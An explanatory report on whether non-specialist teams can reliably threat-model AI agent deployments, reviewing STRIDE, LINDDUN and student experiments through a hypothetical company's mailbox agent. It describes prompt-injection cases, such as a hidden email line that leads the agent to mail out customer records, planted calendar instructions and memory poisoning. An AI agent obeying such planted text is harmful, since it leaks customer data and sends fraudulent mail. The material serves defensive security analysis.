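# Can non-specialist teams reliably threat-model AI agent deployments?

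## What a threat model of an AI agent is and how its reliability is measured

A threat model is a written account of a system, how someone could attack it or how it could fail, and what its owners will do about each problem. Threat modeling is the practice of producing one by examining the system's design. Microsoft first wrote down a method in 1999, and most threat modeling since then has dealt with ordinary software.

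An AI agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model that produces text, chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a company's records. The people who decide what an agent may access are often product managers, IT generalists or office staff, so threat modeling now falls to people who rarely had to do it before. Researchers have partly tested whether they can produce threat models that anyone should rely on. Interpreting the results requires some idea of what a threat model contains and what "reliable" could mean for one.

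### Four questions

Most practitioners organize the work around four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who once ran threat modeling at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of each. The first is "What are we working on?" Many people still ask "What are we building?", but Shostack objects to that wording because it leads a team to analyze the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change. The newer wording also suits a company that deploys an agent, since the company built almost none of the agent itself.

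"What can go wrong?" omits the word "threat" so that an executive or an office manager can answer without first arguing about definitions. "What are we going to do about it?" allows for reducing the risk, removing it, accepting it, or passing it to someone else, such as an insurer.

The last question, "Did we do a good job?", is the one that matters for reliability, and it has the weakest answers. Shostack at first meant something close to a paperwork check of whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, soften the question to whether the job was "good enough". They also hold that everyone can and should threat model. But in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's method, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded that there was no well-established way to measure a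 threat model's quality. In 2020, *Threat modeling* by Yskout, Heyman and colleagues still listed validated quality metrics among the field's unsolved problems.

### Data flow diagrams and the STRIDE table

Teams usually answer the first question with a data flow diagram (DFD), which shows a system's users, processes and data stores, and how data flows between them. Users and outside systems are called external entities. Dotted lines, called trust boundaries, mark where the level of trust or privilege changes.

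STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, is the best-known aid for answering "What can go wrong?" Each type applies only to some kinds of diagram element, so the analyst goes through the diagram one element at a time.

| Threat type | Meaning | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or program | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or resources without permission | Processes, data stores, data flows |
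| Repudiation | Someone can plausibly deny an action | External entities, processes, and data stores that hold logs |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains data they should not have | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | Processes |

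Microsoft built this element-by-element version with non-experts in mind. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports that earlier teams had brainstormed, which left doubts about whether the results were complete and repeatable, even when experts did it. Most people doing the work had at most two hours of recent training. The instruction to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them, and Shostack compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef.

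### An agent in a 40-person company

A hypothetical company of 40 people connects an agent to its mailbox, calendar and customer database and lets it send email. The agent also has a memory, which consists of notes it keeps between tasks. The language model runs on a vendor's computers.

The diagram has one process, the agent software, and four data stores: mailbox, calendar, customer database and memory. The external entities are outside correspondents, employees and the model vendor. Correspondents send mail to the mailbox and invitations to the calendar. The agent reads all four stores and writes to the calendar and memory. It takes requests from employees and answers them, sends text to the vendor and gets the model's output back, and sends mail to correspondents. That makes 13 data flows. One trust boundary separates the company from its correspondents, and another separates it from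 the vendor.

Applying the basic table to these 21 elements gives 63 combinations to consider: 6 for the external entities, 6 for the process, 12 for the stores and 39 for the flows. This is a small system. Shostack says a typical Microsoft diagram has 10 to 150 elements.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a stranger's email could contain a hidden line telling the agent to look up the ten largest customers and mail their details to an outside address. David C explains why this is hard to prevent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers can stop it by keeping commands and data apart, but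 an LLM predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and doesn't separate the two. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and passes on a rule of thumb that an agent reading a stranger's mail should have only a stranger's privileges. This company's agent would then have no access to the customer database while handling outside mail, though using the two together is probably a large part of why the company wanted an agent.

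The database connection is a separate threat. Suppose the company used a login that can read and edit every record, though the agent needs only the contact details of the customer who is writing. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) treats this excess authority as the fundamental problem and notes that it is difficult to reduce without undermining the agent's usefulness. The diagram is little help in finding this threat because it has an arrow for the records the agent reads but none for the improper edits it could make.

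Corrupting an agent's memory has a delayed effect. For example, someone impersonating a supplier writes that the supplier's bank details have changed, the agent stores this as a fact, and three weeks later it puts the false account number into a reply about an invoice. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), whose ranked lists of risks many developers use, includes this kind of memory poisoning in its list for agents.

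The remaining threat does not involve an attacker. For example, an employee asks the agent to send "the Miller quote" to the customer, but the database holds two customers named Miller. The agent sends one of them the other's prices, even though every component works as intended.

### What changes when the system is an agent

Ordinary software follows the steps its programmers wrote, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs and may choose differently next time. It can therefore do the wrong thing even when its code is correct, by misreading what someone wanted or choosing the wrong tool, as *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) points out. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts and argues that the definition of a breach should include harmful behavior that violates no security rule. STRIDE's categories,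 such as spoofing and tampering, do little to prompt a team to consider the Miller mistake. A team might list it under information disclosure, but only if someone had already thought of it.

Data can also act as instructions. *Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) had already criticized DFDs for not distinguishing data that a system treats as data from data that it treats as code. With an agent, that distinction hardly exists. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 permission systems for agents, does not separate the two and instead analyzes a single "task flow" of information and instructions. STRIDE can be adapted to cover some of this. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) classifies untrusted text that enters the model's prompt as tampering, and splits that category because tampering with what the model reads happens at a different boundary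 from tampering with what it executes. This adaptation is sensible, but a first-time user of the table would have to invent it.

Combining permissions also increases an agent's exposure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes that exposure as growing with the product of the agent's tools, memory and credentials, rather than their sum. In the 40-person company, an outsider's words can reach the agent through mail, calendar invitations or whatever earlier mail left in memory. The agent can act by sending mail, changing the calendar or writing to memory. That gives nine routes from a stranger's words to an action, and a payment tool would add three more. An agent that can both read the customer database and send email can leak the whole customer list, which neither permission allows alone. Hernan and colleagues warned in 2006 that threats often appear only when someone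 joins systems that were sound separately, and a team that checks elements one at a time can easily miss those threats.

### Who counts as a non-specialist

A non-specialist is someone who builds, runs or uses a system but has no professional training in security or threat modeling. Non-specialists vary widely in how much they know about security. Microsoft designed its method for engineers with a little security knowledge, and most sales managers have much less. Yskout and colleagues hope that an enthusiastic "security champion", who need not be a security expert, could threat-model a small system. In a later paper on power and threat modeling, Shostack separates a system's creators from outsiders who analyze it, because the two groups differ in what they can find out, what they know how to do and what they are free to change.

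The staff of the 40-person company fall somewhere in between. They cannot inspect the model or redesign the agent, but they know there are two Millers. So evidence about programmers, whether favorable or not, may not apply to them.

Non-specialist teams also lack the support that professional threat modeling relies on. Yskout and colleagues looked at 20 projects by Toreon, a Belgian specialist firm. Each project involved around ten stakeholders, which would be a quarter of the staff at a 40-person company, and took about 69 hours of expert time on average.

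### Precision, recall and agreement

Suppose two teams in the company each write a threat model of the agent. Team A is a pair of IT generalists working from STRIDE. Team B comes from sales and the front office. A consultant has drawn up a reference list of threats, and a scorer marks each threat model against it.

| Threat on the reference list | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instructions hidden in incoming mail | | found |
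| 2. Database login with far too much access | | found |
| 3. False facts planted in memory | | found |
| 4. Agent misreads a request and mails the wrong customer | | found |
| 5. Someone poses as an employee and gives orders | found | |
| 6. A flood of mail stalls the agent | found | |
| 7. Theft of the stored mailbox password | found | |
| 8. No record of whether agent or employee sent a message | found | |
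| 9. Customer data stays with the model vendor | found | found |
| 10. Instructions hidden in a calendar invitation | | found |
| 11. Tampered update to the agent software | found | |
| 12. A former employee's login still works | | |

Team A also reported two threats that do not apply, such as an attack on a web form the company does not have. Team B reported four, none of them the same as Team A's.

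Precision is the share of the reported threats that are correct. Recall is the share of the threats on the reference list that the team found, and it is the usual measure of completeness. With TP for correct threats reported (true positives), FP for incorrect ones (false positives) and FN for threats the team missed (false negatives):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Team A has a precision of 6/8, or 75%, and Team B 6/10, or 60%. Both have a recall of 6/12, or 50%.

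Agreement is how far two analysts or teams give the same threats or ratings for the same system. For lists of threats, a simple measure is the overlap:

agreement = threats both teams reported / threats at least one team reported

The two teams reported 17 different threats between them and shared only one, so their agreement is 1/17, or about 6%. They have equal recall but produced almost entirely different documents. Team A also missed all four of the threats described earlier, but this lowered its recall no more than missing any other four would have, because recall weights every threat equally.

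Two teams are certain to find some of the same threats only when their recall is high. If each finds a share *r* of the same list, they must have at least 2*r* − 1 of the list in common, which is nothing when both find 50% but 60% of the list when both find 80%. One benefit of low agreement is that the teams cover more threats between them. These two teams together found 11 of the 12 threats, but would have found only six if Team B had found the same ones as Team A.

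Ratings call for a different calculation, because people can agree by chance. Suppose two raters sort ten threats into "severe" and "minor", and each calls nine severe but picks a different threat as the minor one. They agree on eight of ten, or 80%. Two raters who each call nine in ten threats severe at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common correction subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the result by one minus chance agreement. Here that gives (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), in which eight people rated 25 threats to a payment protocol for agents, reports 92% raw agreement on severity bands and also gives chance-corrected measures for this reason. Those raters were given a finished list of threats, so their agreement is no evidence that they would have written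 the same list.

### Who wrote the reference list

Recall is only as reliable as the reference list used to calculate it. If the consultant had been a traditional security auditor, the list might have held only items 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12. Team A's recall would then be 75% and Team B's 25%. A consultant who worked from a catalog of agent risks might have listed items 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which would give Team A 25% and Team B 75%. Precision can change too. Under the auditor's list, a scorer who treats every unlisted threat as wrong would count Team B's warning about hidden instructions in mail as a false positive.

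Researchers also have to choose how to count threats. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, had two security experts decide which threats in a published catalog applied to a system that student teams had analyzed. The experts' list averaged 214 threats per team if each threat was counted again for every diagram element, and about 60 if each kind of threat was counted once. The teams found 21 correct threats on average, around a third of the shorter list and a tenth of the longer. The experts reasonably scored against the shorter list, because the instructors had let students report each kind of threat once.

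Other studies use flaws already found in a system, which are solid entries but exclude any that nobody has noticed yet. The OWASP lists mix sources: OWASP (2026) describes its latest ranking for LLM applications as the work of hundreds of experts, with research drawn from thousands of incidents. Prompt injection ranks first even though public databases record few clean cases. OWASP, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes this gap to teams working hard to defend against the attack. That may well be right, but a list based only on incident counts would still look different.

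### Correct, complete, consistent

Precision (whether each reported threat is correct), recall (whether the list is complete) and agreement between teams measure different things, so teams can do well on one and badly on another. A team that reports a single obvious threat has perfect precision even if it misses every other threat. Copying out all 63 combinations from the STRIDE table may give excellent recall, but someone still has to find the dozen that matter. Two teams may agree because they are both right or because they have a shared blind spot, a threat that several analysts or tools miss for the same reason.

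*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows the last problem in a real system similar to the invented one. It studied a small company whose software uses LLMs to read customers' emails and attachments and write market reports. The researchers applied three threat modeling methods adapted to AI and compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications, nine of whose ten categories were relevant. One method, built on STRIDE, covered three categories and missed prompt injection. The other two covered the same four categories. By the measures above, those two methods agree perfectly on categories, but each has a recall of only 44%, and adding the STRIDE-based method covers no further categories.

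The study covered one system, and the researchers did the analysis themselves, so the result is more about the methods than about the people who might use them. Seven of the company's developers read the findings, and they did not consider even the well-covered threats obvious. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". All three methods missed five categories, including excessive agency, the risk that a model has more freedom to act than its task requires. According to the security firm ReversingLabs, OWASP moved that risk from sixth place on its list in 2025 to third in 2026.

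## Student teams using STRIDE on one publishing system

Scandariato and colleagues at KU Leuven were the first to measure how well newcomers use STRIDE. Over three years, they studied 57 final-year master's students in computer science who threat-modeled a system for publishing newspapers online. The students had taken an introductory course on system and network security, and some had also taken one on software security. They were non-specialists, but most could probably read a software design much better than an office manager who sets up an agent.

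### Ten teams with an open book

The main part of the study covers the first two years, with 41 students in ten teams of three to five. They had 7.5 hours of lectures, which included a complete worked example from health care, then a four-hour lab and about ten days to finish at home. Projects like this one made up about half of their course grade. The teams received about 50 pages on the system, including 30 use cases and the architecture diagrams, and instructions to assume it had no login checks, logging or encryption.

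Each team drew a DFD, used the STRIDE table to see which threat types applied to each element, and then looked for specific threats in 12 threat trees from a Microsoft book. A threat tree starts with a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, and branches into the concrete ways it could happen. The students had to decide which leaves (the ends of the branches) applied to their system. For example, a weakness in an encryption protocol did not apply because the system used no encryption. Finally, they wrote up each threat as a short attack scenario.

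The two security experts who had drawn up the reference list scored the reports separately. They counted a threat as correct if it matched a leaf, fit the assumptions and described a realistic attack. They disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats the teams reported, and settled those by discussion. The scores therefore depend little on which expert marked them, although both worked from the same list.

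### Few wrong threats, many missing ones

On average, about four in five of the threats the teams reported were correct (mean precision 0.81), but the teams missed almost two-thirds of the threats on the reference list (mean recall 0.36). The researchers had set 80% as the threshold for a good result on each measure. They published each team's raw counts but not its recall, which can be calculated from the counts.

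| Team | Part of the system analyzed | Diagram elements | Correct | Incorrect | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Journalists and managers | 11 | 18 | 3 | 44 | 86% | 29% |
| 2 | Journalists and managers | 10 | 13 | 2 | 47 | 87% | 22% |
| 3 | Whole system | 26 | 15 | 4 | 45 | 79% | 25% |
| 4 | Whole system | 23 | 22 | 6 | 38 | 79% | 37% |
| 5 | Consumers and advertisers | 10 | 15 | 2 | 45 | 88% | 25% |
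| 6 | Consumers and advertisers | 10 | 38 | 5 | 22 | 88% | 63% |
| 7 | Whole system | 23 | 13 | 4 | 48 | 76% | 21% |
| 8 | Journalists and managers | 13 | 16 | 1 | 44 | 94% | 27% |
| 9 | Consumers and advertisers | 7 | 53 | 15 | 2 | 78% | 96% |
| 10 | Journalists and managers | 10 | 8 | 7 | 52 | 53% | 13% |

Recall ranges from 13% to 96%, with a median of about 26%. Eight of the ten teams are below 40%, and the mean drops to 29% without Team 9. An organization that relied on one such team could therefore expect it to find about a quarter of the listed threats, with a small chance of finding nearly all of them.

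Precision varies much less, with nine of the ten teams between 76% and 94%. A manager who checked each reported threat would rate Team 8's work slightly higher than Team 9's, although Team 8 missed 44 threats and Team 9 missed two.

The teams analyzed different portions of the system, which limits the comparison. The full system was large, so the instructors advised each team to choose a part of it. The two best results came from the part used by consumers and advertisers, where mean recall was 62%, against 23% for the part used by journalists and managers and 28% for the whole system. Attacks by outsiders may be easier to imagine, or a small diagram may leave more time for each element. Recall also varied between teams that analyzed the same part. Team 5 and Team 6 did so with diagrams of the same size, but Team 5 found 25% of the threats on its list and Team 6 found 63%. There were only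 three or four teams per part, and each team picked its own, so the effect of the part can't be separated from the effect of the people.

However, the reference list was about the same length whichever part of the system a team analyzed. Each kind of threat counted only once, so every team had between 55 and 62 threats to find, whether its diagram had 7 elements or 26.

Scandariato and colleagues did not measure how much the teams' lists of threats overlapped. Recall was low enough that two teams could have found the same threats or entirely different ones.

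The researchers looked for patterns in what the teams missed under information disclosure and denial of service, the two types with the most omissions, but found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. Their impression was that the number of threats overwhelmed the students. The trees for denial of service had 20 leaves, and teams missed almost three times as many threats of that type as they found. The teams seem more likely to have stopped early, each at a different place, than to have shared a blind spot. For repudiation, teams reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones, often with scenarios too vague to assess, which suggests that they hadn't understood the category.

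### Hours, difficulty and a harder system

The teams spent an average of 25 person-hours, about half of it finding threats and half writing them up. They found 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 per hour with the write-up included. The diagram of the imaginary 40-person company's agent has 21 elements, while the teams' diagrams averaged 14, so a similar analysis would probably take one employee at least three working days.

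Teams that spent more time did not find more correct threats, so time spent is a poor guide to how complete a threat model is. Doubling the time might still help, because a comparison of ten teams that worked roughly similar hours could reveal only a strong relationship.

The students' ratings of difficulty were a better guide. They generally found the first two steps easy and the other two of normal difficulty. Teams that rated listing the threats as harder found more correct threats, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be perfect). Scandariato and colleagues suggest that being aware of the difficulty leads to better work. Thorough work could also make the task seem harder, since going through every leaf is harder than giving up halfway. Either explanation is a reason to recheck the work of a team that reports finding the task easy.

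In the third year, 16 students in four teams analyzed a version of the system to which they had added user authentication and authorization. On average, their diagrams grew to 47 elements and their hours tripled to 74. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. Only one expert scored these reports, and four teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the figures are close to those of the first two years.

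In the third year, the instructors explicitly asked the teams to write authentication and authorization requirements before using STRIDE. All four teams neglected authentication and assumed that some kind of login existed. After using STRIDE, they called for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, monitoring of suspicious logins and a way for customers to check that the site is genuine. There was no control group, so part of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Still, the before-and-after comparison is useful because recall measures a team against an ideal list, while many companies would otherwise have no threat model at all.

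### Two variants of STRIDE, tested twice

Results from one course at one university could easily be unusual. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a larger experiment with 110 master's students in Gothenburg. They analyzed a home monitoring service in which sensors send data to a gateway that passes it to the cloud. Fourteen teams used STRIDE per element, as in Leuven, and 13 used STRIDE per interaction, analyzing two connected elements together, such as a sensor and the gateway. STRIDE per interaction seems better suited to agents, whose worst threats often come from combinations of elements, but its reference table is larger and harder to use.

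Mean precision was 0.60 with both variants. Recall was 0.62 with the per-element variant and 0.49 with the per-interaction variant. If the variants were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in 100. A strict correction for the experiment's three main measures would require fewer than two times in 100. The evidence that the simpler, per-element variant gives novices more complete results is therefore suggestive at best.

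The Gothenburg teams found fewer correct threats than the Leuven teams, about 14 with the per-element variant against 21. Their recall was higher, at 0.62 against 0.36, because their reference lists were much shorter, with around 23 threats instead of 60. According to Tuma's thesis *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (2021), which reprints the experiment, Tuma built a separate list for each team's diagram and scored the reports against it. The speeds are not directly comparable, because the per-element teams' 4.35 correct threats per hour is for a whole team. With about four people to a team, that is roughly 1.1 per person-hour, which is slower than in Leuven.

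Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison in Amsterdam with 45 students and the same home monitoring system. The students worked in 22 teams, nearly all of them pairs, and had about two hours instead of four. This time the per-interaction teams found more correct threats per hour (3.57 against 2.5) and had slightly higher precision (0.43 against 0.40), but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also could not show that the variants were equivalent, which they defined as being within half a threat per hour and five percentage points of precision of each other.

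One pair accounts for much of the reversal in speed. It listed 10 correct threats in 55 minutes, along with 30 incorrect ones, and without it the per-interaction average falls to about 2.8 correct threats per hour. The replication also left out recall, the only main measure on which the original experiment found a significant difference. There is therefore little evidence to guide a choice between the two variants for a novice team.

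The spread between teams did recur in Amsterdam, where precision ranged from zero to 87%. Two of the 22 teams found no correct threats, and one reported 63 incorrect ones. Some of this spread reflects strict marking, because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as incorrect if the team gave no description or stated no assumption, and a few teams had submitted long lists of categories with little explanation. Such lists would be of little use to an employer either. The variants differed by only three points of precision, so who does the work seems to matter much more than which variant they use.

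Students in Leuven, Gothenburg and Amsterdam all found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four types. This is partly because the STRIDE table applies those two types to fewer elements, but Mbaka and Tuma also suspect that students don't understand how an attacker would bring them about. In the 40-person company, these two types are the most likely to prompt someone to ask why the agent's database login can edit every record, or whether anyone could tell afterward if a message came from the agent or an employee.

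### The same approach applied to privacy

LINDDUN is a privacy method modeled on STRIDE. It also has a table and threat trees, but its seven threat types cover privacy problems, such as someone linking two records to the same person or users not knowing what happens to their data. In the largest of three studies in *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (Wuyts, 2015), 54 master's students worked in pairs, applying LINDDUN to a system for reading household energy meters remotely. Precision was 0.71 and recall 0.56, against a reference list of about 22 threats. The pairs took 33 hours on average.

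Those 54 students remained after 14 others opted out and the researchers excluded 11 for not following instructions. If weaker students were more likely to drop out, 0.56 is too favorable. A company cannot exclude teams that misread the instructions, and may not know which teams did.

A smaller study, with three teams, included people with more experience. Each team had one computer science student and one or two business students with at least five years' experience as information systems auditors. They spent 13 hours on a health records system or an electricity network, including some time preparing presentations. Overall precision was 0.85 and recall 0.375, almost the same as for the Leuven students using STRIDE. *Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology* (2014), the journal article on the LINDDUN studies, calls the results encouraging overall. That is fair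 for precision but generous for recall, since Wuyts had set the same 80% standard as the STRIDE study and the teams in both studies fell well short of it.

### How much the teams thought they had found

Scandariato and colleagues concluded that their students had no idea how many threats they had missed, and warned of overconfidence. They inferred this from difficulty ratings and conversations at the final exams, and had not asked the students directly.

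In Wuyts's study, 73% of the students who used LINDDUN were convinced that they had found all the important threats. When estimating what share of all threats they had found, 29% said at least three-quarters and another 58% said between 50% and 75%. The true average was 56%, so most of them were not far off. Their confidence about the important threats was less justified, because the largest group of missed threats was spoofing, which Wuyts considers highly relevant to privacy. The second largest was disclosure of information. More than half of the students were also confident that every threat they had reported was correct, but on average about 5 in 17 were not.

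The Gothenburg students judged themselves more accurately. Most thought between half and three-quarters of their threats were correct, which fits the measured 60%. Tuma reports that almost half of them also estimated their completeness about right. So novices are not always overconfident. But a team that correctly estimates how many threats it missed still doesn't know what they are. This makes the last of Shostack's four questions, "Did we do a good job?", very hard for a novice team to answer without outside help.

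### Students as stand-ins, and a list from the same book

One objection to all these experiments is that students are not professionals. Scandariato and colleagues reply that students have done about as well as professionals in some tasks, such as choosing requirements or estimating how long a project will take. Those are not security tasks, so the reply is only partly convincing. The few experienced auditors in the small LINDDUN study are better evidence, and studies of working professionals are better still.

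An organization that relies on non-specialists would learn more by comparing these students with its own staff. The students had technical training, hours of lectures, thorough documentation and usually a grade to work for, but they had never worked at a newspaper or run a home monitoring service. Someone in sales would probably be worse at using a threat tree but better at noticing details of the business, such as two customers having the same name.

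The objection to the reference list is more serious. In Leuven the list came from the threat trees that the students themselves were using, so recall measured how thoroughly they went through those trees. This makes the low recall look worse, because the teams missed threats that they only had to look up. But it also makes it hard to judge from the figures how much the teams' work would improve security. A real threat that matched no leaf of the trees would have counted as incorrect, so true precision may be higher than 0.81. A team with a recall of 25% might have found the few threats that could ruin the publisher, or none of them. Even a team that found every threat in the trees could have missed threats that the trees left out.

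Wuyts ran a third study because of this last problem. Three privacy experts analyzed an energy metering system using only their own knowledge, and the researchers compared the experts' threats with the best result LINDDUN could give. After the three studies, Wuyts revised and extended LINDDUN's threat trees.

The catalog's age matters a great deal for agents. The Microsoft book dates from 2006, so a team could find every threat in it and score 100% without mentioning prompt injection. A newer catalog would fix that, but it would not stop people from giving up partway through a long list, a habit that isn't specific to newspaper or meter systems. The percentages are unlikely to carry over to agents, since they varied between courses even with ordinary software. The students also had a full description of the system they were analyzing, while the 40-person company can't inspect its vendor's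 model and would start with much less information.

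## Assumptions in 96 threat models of the same system

The instructors in the newspaper study gave every team the same basic assumptions about the system's security. Teams outside a classroom have to make their own, often with little information, and these assumptions affect which threats they look for. In *What do you assume?*, Corallo, Weber and colleagues (2024) define a security-related assumption as a statement that someone takes to be true, that can turn out to be false, and that reflects a particular point of view. They found few public examples from real projects, so they based this definition on interviews with nine researchers and a review of 53 publications.

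In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) analyzed 640 assumptions written by 96 people, each of whom had threat-modeled the same system alone, using the same diagram.

### The analysts and their task

The participants were 91 master's students on a software engineering course and five practitioners experienced with STRIDE. The system was a commercial online service that produces documents such as invoices and payslips, delivers them by email, through online banking or on paper, and keeps copies in a personal archive for each recipient. The students had already worked on this system in a long design project, and 98% of participants felt they knew it well enough for the task. Only 41% of the students had heard of STRIDE before an introductory lecture. Like a company's own staff, the students knew the system much better than the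 method, though few office managers could read the system's design as easily.

The session lasted two and a half hours and took place on paper. To fit the time, the researchers left out denial of service and elevation of privilege, and limited the exercise to threats from outside the system. Each participant handed in a list of threats and a separate sheet of assumptions. The students averaged about seven threats and seven assumptions, and the experts averaged about ten threats and eight assumptions. Most students (85%) found it difficult to specify their assumptions.

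### What the assumptions were for

Two experts classified the assumptions separately and then settled their differences. They used nine measures, which covered an assumption's role in the threat model, its connection to the system and how specific it was to security. The roles were as follows:

| Role of the assumption | Students (602 assumptions) | Experts (38 assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why a threat is absent | 58% | 74% |
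| Explains why a threat is present | 24% | 18% |
| Explains a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Unclear | 2% | 5% |

Most assumptions excluded threats. For example, one participant assumed that the encryption keys were stored safely, which rules out every attack that starts with a stolen key. Another assumed that the archive software and the data ran on separate machines. This made the threat less urgent, because an attacker who took over the software's machine would not reach the data directly. In contrast, an assumption that a channel was unencrypted made tampering with the messages plausible.

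The time limit may have encouraged people to dismiss threats quickly. Van Landuyt and Joosen reply that companies are short of time too. That seems fair, especially for a team with one afternoon to threat-model an agent.

The experts used a larger share of their assumptions to exclude threats than the students did, but one person could easily account for the difference. The shares would have matched if six of the experts' assumptions had served another purpose, and the average expert wrote more than six. The experts also seemed to use more attack vocabulary, while the students wrote more about countermeasures. Van Landuyt and Joosen do not draw strong conclusions from only five experts.

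About 65% of the assumptions referred to a specific element of the diagram, usually only one. Around 40% were that the system had some security measure, such as encrypted passwords. Sixteen percent added detail about the data flows, and 13% clarified what the trust boundary meant, for instance by stating that employees could reach the stored data from outside. About 12% relied on trust in some outside party, and 9% concerned what attackers could or would do. Some assumptions fell into more than one of these groups.

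An ordinary DFD doesn't show much of this information, so participants had to supply it themselves. Van Landuyt and Joosen conclude that threat modeling should not rely on DFDs alone. A diagram of an agent leaves even more to assume, including how the model treats the text it reads and what data the vendor keeps. People modeling an agent would probably make more assumptions than these students did and know less about whether those assumptions were true.

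### How much the participants differed

Some of the published examples contradict each other. One assumption was that nobody would tamper with the internal data flows because they stayed on a local network, while another was that an attacker could reach those flows through a backdoor. Similarly, one assumption was that the email provider was trustworthy, and another was that outside services were not malicious but still should not be trusted. A participant who made the first assumption in either pair had less to examine than one who made the second.

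Van Landuyt and Joosen did not count such contradictions or compare the participants' threat lists. Their study shows that people with identical starting material make very different kinds of assumptions, but it does not show how much these differences contribute to disagreement between threat models. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024), a web page about the study, has both sets of assumptions available for download, so anyone could now check the contradictions.

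The number of assumptions on a sheet had no discernible relationship to the number of threats listed. Most assumptions excluded some threats, so making more assumptions may still have led people to list fewer threats. Diligent participants may have written more of both, which would hide this effect.

The researchers judged 39 of the students' assumptions (6.5%) and one of the experts' to be clearly implausible. These came from 23 of the 91 students and one of the five experts. For example, one participant assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, though the reports reveal who has received and read a document. The researchers did not try to establish whether the remaining assumptions were true, so some of those may also have been false.

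An earlier study suggests that these patterns are not specific to STRIDE. *A descriptive study of assumptions made in LINDDUN privacy threat elicitation* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2020) applied the same nine measures to privacy threat models of a smart metering system. Van Landuyt and Joosen later reported that the results were largely similar, except that LINDDUN led to more assumptions. They attribute this to privacy threat types being more specific and less intuitive. That may be right, but the system was different too, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the increase.

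Neither study examined why one person assumes something that another does not. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) describes a planned experiment on part of that question. The experiment uses the same home monitoring system as Mbaka and Tuma's comparison of STRIDE variants in Amsterdam, but it is a separate study. After about three hours of training, half of the students would look for threats, all using the same diagram, and the other half would prioritize a finished list of threats and propose fixes. The researchers would test whether gender, educational background or nationality affected the results, including the balance between assumptions about security and assumptions about what the system does. They expected no differences in the results themselves, but expected women to rate their own work lower.

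No results from this experiment seem to have been published. *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive* (Mbaka, 2025) summarizes four doctoral papers, none of which is this experiment, and the selected publications on Tuma's website don't include it either. *PhD defence W.B. Mbaka* (Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, 2026) lists a September 2026 defense for a thesis on human judgments of security threats, which may contain some results. Even if it does, counting types of assumptions would not show whether two people had made opposite assumptions.

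### Two lists for one mailbox agent

Two careful teams can disagree about the mailbox agent in the imaginary 40-person company because they make different assumptions. Suppose both teams have the same diagram and, following the STRIDE table, consider tampering with incoming mail. They ask what an attacker could achieve by writing or altering an email.

Team C assumes that the agent treats incoming mail as data and follows instructions only from employees, so a stranger can give it false information but can't tell it what to do. The team therefore rules out every attack that begins with a planted instruction and spends its time on false information. Later it reaches the flow from the mailbox to the agent, and then the flow from the agent to the model vendor. The same text passes through both, so the team applies the same assumption and again rules out planted instructions. It never writes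 up the attacks that use them, so nobody considers how likely or harmful those attacks are.

With this one assumption, Team C dismisses six of the nine routes from a stranger's words to an action by this agent. Three of the six start with mail, and three start with whatever mail left in the agent's memory. The team never considers the other three routes, which start with calendar invitations.

Team D assumes that incoming mail may carry instructions, so it lists those attacks and decides to restrict the agent. It then assumes that the agent will have no access to its memory or the customer database while handling outside mail, which excludes a different group of threats.

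| Threat | Team C | Team D |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden line in an email makes the agent send out the customer list | missing | listed |
| A hidden line in an email makes the agent send fraudulent mail in the company's name | missing | listed |
| A false change to a supplier's bank details ends up in memory | listed | missing |
| The agent answers an email from one Miller with the other Miller's prices | listed | missing |
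| Instructions hidden in a calendar invitation reach the agent | missing | missing |

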